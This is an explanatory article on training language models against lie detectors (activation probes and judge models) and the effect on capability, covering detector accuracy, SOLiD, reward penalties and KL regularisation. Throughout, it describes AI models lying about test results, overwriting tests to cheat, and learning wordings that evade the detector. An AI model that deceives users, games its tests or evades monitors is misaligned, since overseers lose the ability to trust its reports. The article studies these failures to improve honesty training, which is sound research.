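# Training language models with lie detectors: what it does to their capabilities

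## Lie detectors, honesty and capability: the basic ideas

A lie detector for a language model is a classifier that estimates whether a response is deceptive. Some detectors take the response's text as input, while others use the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the response. Researchers first built lie detectors to monitor models, but developers can also use them in training, by scoring the model's responses and lowering the score of any response the detector flags as a lie.

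A coding assistant might run a test suite, see three tests fail, and tell the user that everything passed. When the lie detector flags the reply, the training program applies a penalty and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make such replies less likely. The developer repeats this over many thousands of replies. Is the resulting model worse at coding, equally good, or better?

Training against a lie detector could plausibly reduce a model's capabilities, leave them unchanged or improve them. Detectors make mistakes, so some of the penalties fall on truthful replies, and the model may lose useful behaviour along with the lies. Or the training may change only what the model reports and leave its coding alone. Or a model that can no longer earn reward by claiming success may start to earn it by fixing the failing tests. The training may also teach the model phrasings that the detector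 misses, so that it lies as often as before without getting caught.

### From activations to a verdict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. It learns the weights from examples labelled as lies or truthful responses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a linear probe on the middle layer's activations at the last token of the response. The probe was a logistic regression, which converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

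To classify responses by their scores, someone has to pick a threshold above which a response counts as a lie. Suppose a probe gives four lies the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives five truthful responses 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags three of the four lies, a true positive rate (TPR) of 75%. It also flags one of the five truthful responses, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but misses another lie, so the TPR drops to 50%. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 catches every lie but raises the FPR to 40%.

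Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful response. The example has 20 such pairs, and the lie scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A detector that guesses at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

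A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% only 18.9%. A penalty in training depends on which side of the threshold a response falls, so the TPR at a tolerable FPR is the more relevant measure.

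When lies are rare, even a detector with a small FPR can lead to penalties for more truthful replies than lies. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 replies are lies, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 90 lies and 99 truthful replies.

A detector can work without looking inside the model. An honesty classifier, or judge, is a second language model that reads the response and grades it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave such a judge the whole transcript, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). They asked it for a grade from 0 to 10 and counted 8 or more as a lie.

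### How good the detectors are

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) did much to start this line of work. The researchers assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, fed them to two language models and recorded the activations. They then trained a small neural network (more complex than a linear probe) on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With each model's best layer, the network averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. On sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, accuracy at the best layer was about 64% with the default threshold of 0.5, and 71% after the researchers tuned the threshold on part of the data. Although the paper's title refers to lying, the labels recorded whether a sentence was true, and the experiments did not establish that a model was lying.

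Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, targeted deception more directly by training linear probes on the contrast between activations under prompts that call for honesty and prompts that call for deception. According to Cundy and Gleave's summary, the probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at an FPR of 1%. Results like these make training with a detector look feasible.

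When Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute rebuilt the method, they could reproduce the original result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method was described as setting the threshold from one averaged score per response, but the code used the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the calibration responses. With the calibration corrected, the true positive rate (TPR) on a role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. At that rate, a developer who trained on the detector would leave about one lie in four unpunished, rather than one in 25.

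The same team also tested detectors on 13 models that it had trained to hide something and deny it, such as a model that acts as if it knows the user's gender but claims not to. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truthful responses passed. Chance is 0.5. The median for the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. A new probe that reads the activations after the question "did you lie?" scored 0.65. The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82, but the team had selected models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning. On prompted lies, however, all the detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 openly available models.

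A probe may also track something other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets in which true answers lack a property that usually accompanies truth, while false answers have it. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The test compares the probe's scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of three such tests, and many responded strongly to instruction compliance or to how likely the wording was. This matters for capability as well as honesty, because if a developer penalises responses with a probe that partly measures compliance, the training will change how the model follows instructions, whatever its effect on lying.

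### Preference learning, reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard three-step method for training a model on judgements about responses. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People then compare responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict how well people would like a given response. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Methods that learn from comparisons are called preference learning. A lie detector can be used in the comparisons or in the score. In SOLiD, the scheme that Cundy and Gleave tested, it determines which responses go to a trusted labeller.

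The model being trained is called the "policy", and training methods differ in whose responses it learns from. On-policy training uses responses that the model generates during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Off-policy training uses a fixed set of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is usually off-policy. It skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response in each stored pair relative to the rejected one.

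Off-policy training is limited by its fixed dataset. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out that a finite dataset cannot cover every possible prompt and response, and that the trained model often does poorly on unfamiliar ones. When training uses a lie detector, the fixed dataset may also help prevent the model from learning to fool it, because the detector never scores the model's own wordings. In on-policy training, the model can happen to produce a wording that fools the detector, be rewarded for it, and then produce more like it.

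Reward alone is a risky target, because a model can learn to exploit the errors of whatever assigns the reward. Developers therefore usually charge the model for moving away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The quantity that training maximises is then

$J = R - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$

where $R$ is the reward, including any deduction for a flagged lie. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate: for each token, take the logarithm of the policy's probability and subtract the logarithm of the reference's. If the reference gave a word a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.6, the difference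 is about 1.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ that word costs 0.11 points of reward.

The optimal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that this policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(R/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model produces one undetectable lie for every 10,000 honest answers, and the lie earns one point more. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the lie by about 2.7, which leaves it very rare. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000, which makes the lie more than twice as common as the honest answer. Actual training runs may not reach this optimum, but the reward still pushes them toward the lie.

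The KL penalty also affects capability. The reference model can already write code and do arithmetic, so a policy that stays close to it should keep most of those skills. But a strong penalty also limits how much the model can improve. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, compares training methods on both reward and KL distance, because slightly more reward may not be worth a much greater distance.

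### Honesty and accuracy

A model is honest when it says what it represents as true. If it is mistaken, its honest answer will be inaccurate, meaning false.

Researchers need a test for what a model "represents" or "believes" that does not assume an inner life. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers from the model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie. If the model takes a consistent stance, they treat it as the model's default belief and count any response that contradicts it as a lie.

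Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, and the correct answer to each is "yes". The numbers below are invented.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Represents "yes", says "yes": 60 | Represents "no", says "no": 25 |
| Lying | Represents "no", says "yes": 5 | Represents "yes", says "no": 10 |

The model gets 65 questions right. On five of those, it tried to mislead but gave the correct answer by accident. Suppose that a perfect lie detector is added to training and the model stops lying. The ten questions it lied about despite representing the right answer become correct, the five accidental truths become errors, and the score rises to 70. Removing lies cannot raise the score further, because the model represents the wrong answer to the other 30 questions. On 25 of them, it was honestly mistaken from the start. A perfect lie detector checks whether the model's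 answer matches what the model represents, so it does not flag these mistakes, and the training contains no penalty that could correct them.

The score depends on how a lie is defined. Cooney and colleagues define it as a false statement that the model believes to be false, which excludes the accidental truths. A detector built to that definition would not flag those five answers, and the score would rise to 75. The gain would still come only from questions on which the model's belief was already correct.

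It is harder to tell whether a real detector recognises dishonesty or falsehood, partly because of how researchers build the data. To be sure that a false answer is a lie, they discard questions whose answers the model may not know. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. For their prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This labelling is sensible, but it removes honest mistakes from the data. Nearly every remaining lie is false and nearly every honest answer is true, so a probe that learned to recognise falsehood would score about as well as one that learned to recognise dishonesty. Researchers cannot tell from such data how either probe would treat an honest mistake.

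Hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, make the distinction even less clear. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that has written "Pluto is the smallest". Each word was a likely continuation, but few true sentences begin that way, and the model they tried went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, which is false. They argue that a model's activations can indicate that such a statement is false once the model has written it. If so, a detector that reads activations could flag errors that people wouldn't ordinarily call lies, and penalising those errors might make the model more accurate than the table implies.

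### Tax, neutrality and spillover

An alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up to make a model safer. The blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into lost performance, development costs such as researcher time and computing power, and delay before release. Training with a lie detector will add to development costs because somebody has to label examples and run the detector. It is harder to determine whether it also reduces performance. The answer affects adoption, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use safety techniques that are simple to implement and do little damage to general capabilities.

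*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the performance tax as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score afterwards. A model that falls from 60 to 57 has a tax of three points. Training is capability-neutral if performance on tasks unrelated to honesty stays the same within measurement error. A capability spillover is a gain in the model's skill or general usefulness from work meant for safety.

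Other kinds of safety training have clearly reduced capabilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that teaching reasoning models to handle harmful requests safely lowered their scores on three reasoning benchmarks, and that the training data that restored safety more effectively also reduced reasoning accuracy more. A single intervention can also raise one score while lowering another, so reporting only one benchmark can mislead. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening an alignment signal on Qwen2.5-7B lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.2 to 65.5, but raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 56.4 to 61.1. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same change lowered the mathematics score by only about two points and raised the TruthfulQA score by nearly seven.

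Small effects on capability are hard to distinguish from noise. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compared a model's test scores with and without a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and found that the prompt lowered them slightly. On one language benchmark, trivial formatting choices changed the score much more than the prompt did.

Comparing a model before and after training has an additional problem when a lie detector is used, because the detector is only one part of the training. A more informative comparison is with a control run that starts from the same model and uses the same prompts, number of steps and $\beta$, but leaves out the detector's verdict. Suppose the original model scores 60 on a coding benchmark, the control run 57 and the run with the detector 56. The score fell by four points after training with the detector, but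 the detector accounts for only one of them. If repeated runs differ by a point anyway, the detector appears to have no effect. If the control run had instead scored 64 and the detector run 61, the before-and-after comparison would have shown a one-point gain and hidden the three points lost to the detector.

On tasks unrelated to honesty, a tax means the trained model scores reliably below the control run, neutrality means the scores don't differ beyond the noise, and spillover means the trained model scores reliably higher. Researchers also have to measure the deception rate in the same runs, using something other than the detector used in training, because a model that has only learned to evade that detector could pass every coding test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues more generally for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must worsen the other.

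A better score on factual questions is the hardest result to interpret, because the model may be stating answers it previously withheld or may have become better at working them out. A developer can distinguish the two by asking the original model the same questions when it has no incentive to lie. If the original model answers correctly, the training has made the model more honest and its answers more useful, without adding knowledge. Researchers also disagree about how far honesty benchmarks simply track general capability.

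## How a detector's verdict enters training

Suppose a coding assistant fixes a bug and replies that all the tests now pass. The reply is true, but the lie detector scores it 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the 0.5 threshold for a lie. Whether this mistake lowers the model's reward depends on how the developer uses the detector.

The developer might use the detector's flag to choose who labels the reply, subtract the detector's score from the reward, or use the score to pick the best of several replies. The training could also act directly on the model's activations. Or the developer could leave the reply's reward unchanged and grade a separate report for honesty.

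### Choosing who labels a response

In SOLiD, the detector helps to produce the preference data and has no further role in training. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, start with a set of prompts and two responses to each. The detector scores every response. A low-cost labeller grades the responses that pass, and a trusted labeller, who costs more but recognises lies more reliably, grades the flagged ones. The two grades then determine how likely response A is to beat response B:

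$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \dfrac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$

If A's grade $R_A$ is 1 and B's grade $R_B$ is −1, A wins about 88% of such comparisons. The experiments used fixed grades in place of both labellers.

The reward model then learns from these comparisons. The detector does not score the language model's new responses during reinforcement learning, so training puts only indirect pressure on the detector. But if the low-cost labeller prefers lies that the detector misses, the reward model can learn to score such lies highly, and the language model can learn to produce them. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the incentive to lie remains wherever the detector fails.

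In the bug-fix example, the flagged reply goes to the trusted labeller, who runs the tests, finds that they pass and grades the reply correctly. The flag doesn't lower the model's grade, but the developer pays for an unnecessary check.

SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper variant, drops the trusted labeller and gives every flagged response the grade of a detected lie. The true reply about the bug fix therefore gets −1 instead of 1. If the other response in the pair is a lie that the detector also caught, the true reply's chance of being preferred falls from 88% to 50%. One such error will hardly affect a reward model trained on thousands of pairs, but if the detector regularly flags short, confident reports of success, the reward model will learn to score them lower, even when they are true.

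Cundy and Gleave explain that low-cost labellers are useful because, when the model is honest, they can still tell better answers from worse ones, for example by noticing whether a response solved the user's problem. Labelling can therefore preserve the training signal for capability, provided that the trusted labeller also grades quality. A trusted labeller who checked only for lies would give good and bad honest answers the same grade.

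### Subtracting the score from the reward

In reinforcement learning, each response already has a task reward $R$. The developer can subtract the detector's score $s$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$:

$R' = R - \alpha s$

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used this formula to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe's score could be negative, so a response that scored as clearly non-sycophantic received extra reward.

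The weight has to be large enough that lying gets less reward than honesty, but a larger weight also increases the penalty on honest replies that the detector wrongly flags. In the example, suppose the reward model cannot run the tests, so it gives 1 to any reply that reports success and 0 to any that reports failure. The last three columns show $R'$ at different weights.

| Reply | $R$ | $s$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.3$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
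|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug and says so (wrongly flagged) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.60 |
| Fails but claims success | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.17 | −0.80 |
| Fails and admits it | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.20 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, a model that has failed earns more by lying than by admitting it. At $\alpha = 2$, lying no longer pays, but admitting failure earns more than the wrongly flagged fix, so the training favours failure over success. Only weights between 1.25 and about 1.43 put the three replies in the right order. If the detector had given the wrongly flagged fix a score of 0.2, any weight between 1.25 and 10 would have worked. A detector that separates lies from truthful replies more clearly therefore allows a much wider range of weights.

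The model may also find a way to fix the bug without incurring the penalty. A correct reply with a detector score of 0.1 earns more reward than all three replies in the table at every weight shown. If rewording the report is enough to get that score, the false positive changes the model's phrasing but not its coding. But if the detector responds to something about the fix itself, such as an unusual but correct method, the penalty discourages that method.

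A developer also has to account for the scales of the reward and the probe's score. Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 responses to each prompt in a set about poems and measured how much the two scores varied. They then set the penalty's weight so that its standard deviation was, on average, 75% of the original reward's, which gave the reward more influence than the penalty.

The formula above penalizes every response in proportion to its score, even if the score is well below the threshold. *hacktrace* (2026), which deals with cheating in code generation, used weights of 2 and 10 and tracked the penalty that honest, passing solutions still received late in training. Such a solution with a score of only 0.05 would lose half a point at a weight of 10. Under GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, a deduction that is equal across the whole group has no effect. Penalties reduce capability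 when they fall more heavily on good solutions than on bad ones.

The developer can instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each flagged response. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) took this approach in a coding task where a small model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded it. The paper calculated the average reward under a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. It was 0.8 points for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, given that the model was solving about 35% of the problems. If the model had solved very few, cheating would have had the higher average reward despite the penalty, so a penalty that is large enough on easy problems can be too small on hard ones.

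The simulated monitor made its mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to exploit. Wong and colleagues found that, with real probes and judges, frequent or heavy penalties could suppress cheating but were also more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor.

A probe can be accurate before training and still make a poor reward. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a linear probe could identify correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. This is weak evidence about lie detectors, since the model had only half a billion parameters and the probe measured correctness rather than lying.

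When a detector scores each token, the developer must choose how to combine the scores, and this choice affects what the model learns. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes adding up the penalties, averaging them or taking the largest. If the developer adds them up, a long honest answer receives a larger total penalty than a short one, which encourages short answers even when the task needs detail.

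The other choice is which model's activations the probe uses. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, fed the trained model's text into a frozen copy of the original model and ran their probes on the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's own activations could therefore affect its score only if they changed its text. The researchers also multiplied the probe's score by grades for legibility and for staying on topic, so that a response could not earn a high reward by satisfying the probe alone.

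### Choosing among several responses

In best-of-n sampling, the model generates $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The score can come from the detector alone or from the penalised reward $R'$. Papadatos and Freedman tested their penalty this way, with up to 32 responses per prompt.

If the developer uses the detector to select responses only when the model is in use, the model's parameters and skills stay the same. Selection takes extra computing power and may pick a worse answer. To change the model, the developer can fine-tune it on the selected responses. A simpler alternative is to discard all flagged responses from the training data.

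Wrongly flagging the bug fix may do little harm. If ten of the 32 replies fix the bug, the detector will probably pass at least one of them. But if a problem is so hard that only one reply is correct, a wrong flag can remove the only solution. Filtered training data may therefore contain too few solutions to hard problems, even if the detector makes the same proportion of mistakes on hard and easy ones.

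Generating more responses also gives the detector more chances to make a mistake that changes which response is selected. Suppose that one response in 100 is a lie that the detector misses and that scores higher than any honest response. With one sample, the user gets such a lie 1% of the time. With 32, this rises to about 28%, because best-of-n selects such a lie whenever the samples include one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general rule that the weight on a response grows with $U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is its rank by reward among the model's possible responses, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. As $n$ increases, nearly all the weight moves to the highest-scoring responses, even if they score well only because the detector is wrong.

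### Training the activations

When the detector's score enters the reward as a number, training can only make a given response more or less likely. If the detector is a probe, the developer can also calculate how each activation contributes to the score. Training then changes the parameters so that the same response produces different activations and a lower score.

Suppose a linear probe uses two activations with weights of 2 and −1. If the activations are 3 and 1, the score is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Changing them to 2.8 and 1.1 lowers the score to 4.5. Training can do this without altering the response, so a lower score is poor evidence that the model has become more honest.

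In 2023, Zou and colleagues brought together methods for finding and changing concepts in a model's activations under the name "representation engineering". Fel and colleagues have since put several such methods into a common form. The quantity that training minimises is the ordinary task loss plus a weighted penalty:

$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\omega$

Here $\omega$ measures the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\alpha$ above. In reinforcement learning, the developer can "detach" the probe's score, treating it as a plain number, or "attach" it, letting training adjust the activations behind it. In the team's experiments on cheating, attaching the score badly damaged the original probe's accuracy even when the model cheated less, but a new linear probe trained on the changed activations could still detect the concept. With the score detached, the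 original probe remained largely reliable.

The penalty could harm capabilities because the model may need the concept for legitimate work. Fel and colleagues point out that a model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. Similarly, a model has to represent deception to check contracts for fraud or write a detective story. If the penalty removes that representation, the model could become worse at both tasks. In the bug-fix example, the false positive would also change activations that the model produces while answering correctly.

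Fel and colleagues propose a more selective alternative, which penalises the model for relying on a concept. The penalty depends on how much the output changes when the activations move in the direction of that concept. A model that screens job applications can then represent an applicant's gender without penalty, as long as its score doesn't depend on it. They report that their methods largely preserved task performance in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They tested the methods on image classification and on language problems such as cheating, sycophancy and harmful content, so the results don't directly show what would happen with a lie detector.

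### Grading a separate report

A developer can also reward honesty without changing the reward for the main answer. The model first completes the task and earns its usual reward. The developer then prompts it for a report on the answer, and the honesty grade applies only to that report. In confession training, for example, the model has to state whether it broke any instructions or took shortcuts.

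For the separation to work, the training algorithm must apply the task reward to the answer's tokens and the honesty reward to the report's tokens. If the developer added the two rewards and applied the total to every token, a wrongly flagged report would again count against the answer.

With separate rewards, the bug fix keeps its full point. Suppose the model truthfully reports that all the tests passed, and the detector flags this report with a score of 0.8. At $\alpha = 2$, the report loses 1.6 points, while a false confession that some tests failed would lose only 0.2 if the detector scored it 0.1. The model has the same incentive to fix bugs, but it also has an incentive to confess to failures that did not happen.

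Prasad and colleagues used a related design to reduce hallucinations. When their probes flagged a claim, a separate prompt asked the model to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes then graded the retraction or correction, and the original answer received no reward or penalty. Even so, the trained model hallucinated 10% less in its ordinary answers. The same parameters produce the answer and the follow-up, so training on one can improve or worsen the other.

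A separate report also does not directly discourage lies in the main answer. If the reward model rewards claims of success, the assistant can keep making false ones and receive a second reward for confessing afterwards. The report helps only if someone acts on the confession.

The table below compares the designs. The two forms of labelling have separate rows because they treat false positives so differently.

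| Use of the detector | Pressure on the detector | Exposure to false positives | Effect on the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling with a trusted labeller (SOLiD) | Indirect, through the reward model | Extra checks, but little or no lost reward | Small if the trusted labeller also grades quality |
| Labelling without one (SOLiD-Defer) | Indirect, through the reward model | Truthful responses get the grade of a lie | The reward model may undervalue some good answers |
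| Subtracting the score | Direct, on every sampled response | Each false positive costs up to $\alpha$ when scores run from 0 to 1 | The penalty competes with it and can outweigh it |
| Selection or filtering | Increases with the number of samples in best-of-n | Correct answers may drop out, especially on hard problems | Unchanged for each response, but the winner may have a lower one |
| Training the activations | Strongest when the score is attached | Activations behind truthful answers change too | Unchanged, but the penalty may damage representations that the task needs |
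| Grading a separate report | Direct, but only through the report | The report loses reward and the answer does not | Unchanged, though shared parameters can still alter the answers |

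## How training against a detector can cost capability

A lie detector that catches almost every lie usually flags many truthful answers too. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful responses.

### False positives

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 responses, of which 2% are lies, and the detector flags 99% of lies and 10% of truthful responses. It flags 198 of the 200 lies and 980 of the 9,800 truthful responses, so 83% of its flags are wrong.

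A trusted reviewer who checks every flagged response reads 1,178 of them to find 198 lies. If the training program instead rejects flagged responses automatically, as in SOLiD-Defer, it penalizes about five true answers for every lie.

Raising the threshold slightly greatly reduces the number of truthful answers flagged. The same detector caught about 91% of lies at an FPR of 1%. On the 10,000 responses, it would flag 182 lies and 98 truthful answers, which is 16 fewer lies and 882 fewer truthful answers than at the lower threshold. This leaves little room to raise the threshold further, because Cundy and Gleave recommend a TPR above 90%. With less sensitive detectors, their GRPO-trained models often learned to lie without being flagged.

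The damage also depends on which true answers the detector flags. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,800 truthful answers use an unusual method, and the detector flags 600 of those and 380 of the other 8,800. The FPR is still 10%. If the reward is 1 for an answer that passes and −1 for one that is flagged, the average reward is −0.2 for the unusual answers and about 0.91 for the others. Training would push the model away from the unusual method even though every answer that used it was true.

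Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the FPR at a TPR of 90%. When they trained the detector on the same kind of data that they later used to train the model, the FPR stayed below 3% for all models above one billion parameters. When they trained it on a different dataset, the FPR exceeded 30% for Qwen models. The worst case was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Its detector had learned from other models' responses, and at high TPRs it flagged more than half of the Llama model's own truthful responses. At an FPR of 50%, the detector in the example would flag 4,900 true answers, about 25 for every lie.

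Automatic rejection did not make the models more deceptive, even in tests where the false positive rate reached roughly 50%, but nobody knows whether it made them less useful. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not study the effect on broader capabilities. Both SOLiD studies used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response, and Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the dataset has no measure of response quality. Neither study therefore estimates how much false positives reduce capability.

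### Limits on learning

A KL penalty discourages large changes in behaviour, whether the change is a new way to lie or a new way to solve problems. Cundy and Gleave's default was $\beta = 0.1$. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, lowering $\beta$ below 0.05 produced models that told undetected lies in about 90% of their responses, while raising it drove deception towards zero. DPO, which learns off-policy, kept deception under 25% at realistic true positive rates, and the strength of its penalty made little difference. A developer who wants honesty therefore has reason to choose a strong penalty or off-policy training, and either could reduce how much the model learns.

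The earlier formula for the optimal policy, with its factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$, indicates when a penalty reduces capability. The table gives the optimal policy's success rate when a correct solution earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0.

| Success rate before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | almost 100% |
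| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2% | almost 100% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty has little effect on problems the model already solves sometimes, but it prevents most of the possible progress on problems the model almost never solves. In practice the loss would be smaller than in the bottom row, because a training run that samples about eight responses per prompt would rarely find a one-in-a-million solution even without the penalty.

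A given $\beta$ penalizes long responses more, because the divergence adds up over tokens. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token, a 100-token reply accumulates a divergence of 1 and loses 0.1 points at $\beta = 0.1$. A 5,000-token chain of thought accumulates 50 and loses 5 points, far more than the reward for a correct answer. Cundy and Gleave capped responses at 103 tokens, so their $\beta$ could restrict a reasoning model much more than it restricted theirs.

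Recent reasoning models mostly use weaker penalties. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.02 for mathematics. *Euston* (2026), which trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model against mathematical sycophancy, used 0.001 and notes that such a low value makes it essential to test general capability afterwards. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with tools, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, dropped the penalty entirely, and *Olmo 3* describes no resulting instability. Cundy and Gleave doubted that their level of regularisation would be practical for frontier models.

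A small coefficient does not necessarily mean that the model moves far, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed the KL divergence at 0.15 and adjusted the penalty to hold it there. They compare this with an Olmo 3 run in which a reasoning model trained with no penalty reached a final divergence of 0.075. If the two figures are comparable, that model moved only half as far as the SOLiD limit allowed, so the limit would not have restricted its training. More aggressive training could go well beyond 0.15.

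Experiments that remove the KL penalty give some idea of how much it limits capability gains. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5 to 54.0 without the penalty and to 53.4 with it, so the penalty reduced a 12.5-point gain by 0.6 points. On the hardest of the five, the AIME competition problems, the run with the penalty scored slightly higher, so the theoretical disadvantage on hard problems did not appear. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different penalty strengths.

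In several other experiments, removing the penalty did harm:

- *SpatialThinker* (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to reason about images. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 it averaged 73.7% on a vision benchmark, and without the penalty it did noticeably worse, particularly on three-dimensional tasks.
- In *ReNCE* (2026), dropping the penalty lowered the average mathematics score of a Qwen3-4B model, with the largest fall on the 2024 AIME problems.
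- *APO* (2025) found that a model for text and images learned reasoning tasks faster without a penalty, but its reasoning later started to decline and it scored lower on general benchmarks.
- *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a two-part KL loss on Qwen3-1.7B. Without the part that preserves existing skills, the model forgot much of its mathematics.

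These were small models, and where the coefficient is known, it was 0.01, a tenth of Cundy and Gleave's. The results suggest that a mild penalty lowers scores by a few tenths of a point or even raises them. They don't show how capability is affected by a penalty strong enough to keep a model honest when the detector is mediocre.

The way a developer programs the penalty also matters. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and college science. Training was stable when they subtracted the usual estimate of the divergence from the reward. When they added that estimate to the loss instead, its average pull towards the reference was zero, and training became unstable at several values of $\beta$. A developer who made this mistake could lose performance without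 gaining any protection against lying. Across their experiments, the versions that computed the pull correctly also scored better on both mathematics and the sciences that the training did not cover.

Off-policy training has a different limitation. A model trained on stored pairs of solutions can learn which one is better, but it gets no reward for finding a third that beats both. Cundy and Gleave note that DPO usually performs worse than GRPO, but they compared the two only on deception.

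*ReNCE* provides indirect evidence of how DPO's fixed dataset could reduce capability. It compared two versions of its method, both without a KL penalty and with the same number of updates. The version that made 128 updates before generating new responses, and so trained mostly on old ones, did significantly worse than the version that trained on fresh responses. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 ignore some low-scoring responses once the policy has moved too far from the version that wrote them, because learning from them can destabilise training. Both cases involve reinforcement learning on stale responses, which is a milder problem than DPO's fixed dataset, and neither measures how much capability a developer would lose by choosing DPO to train for honesty.

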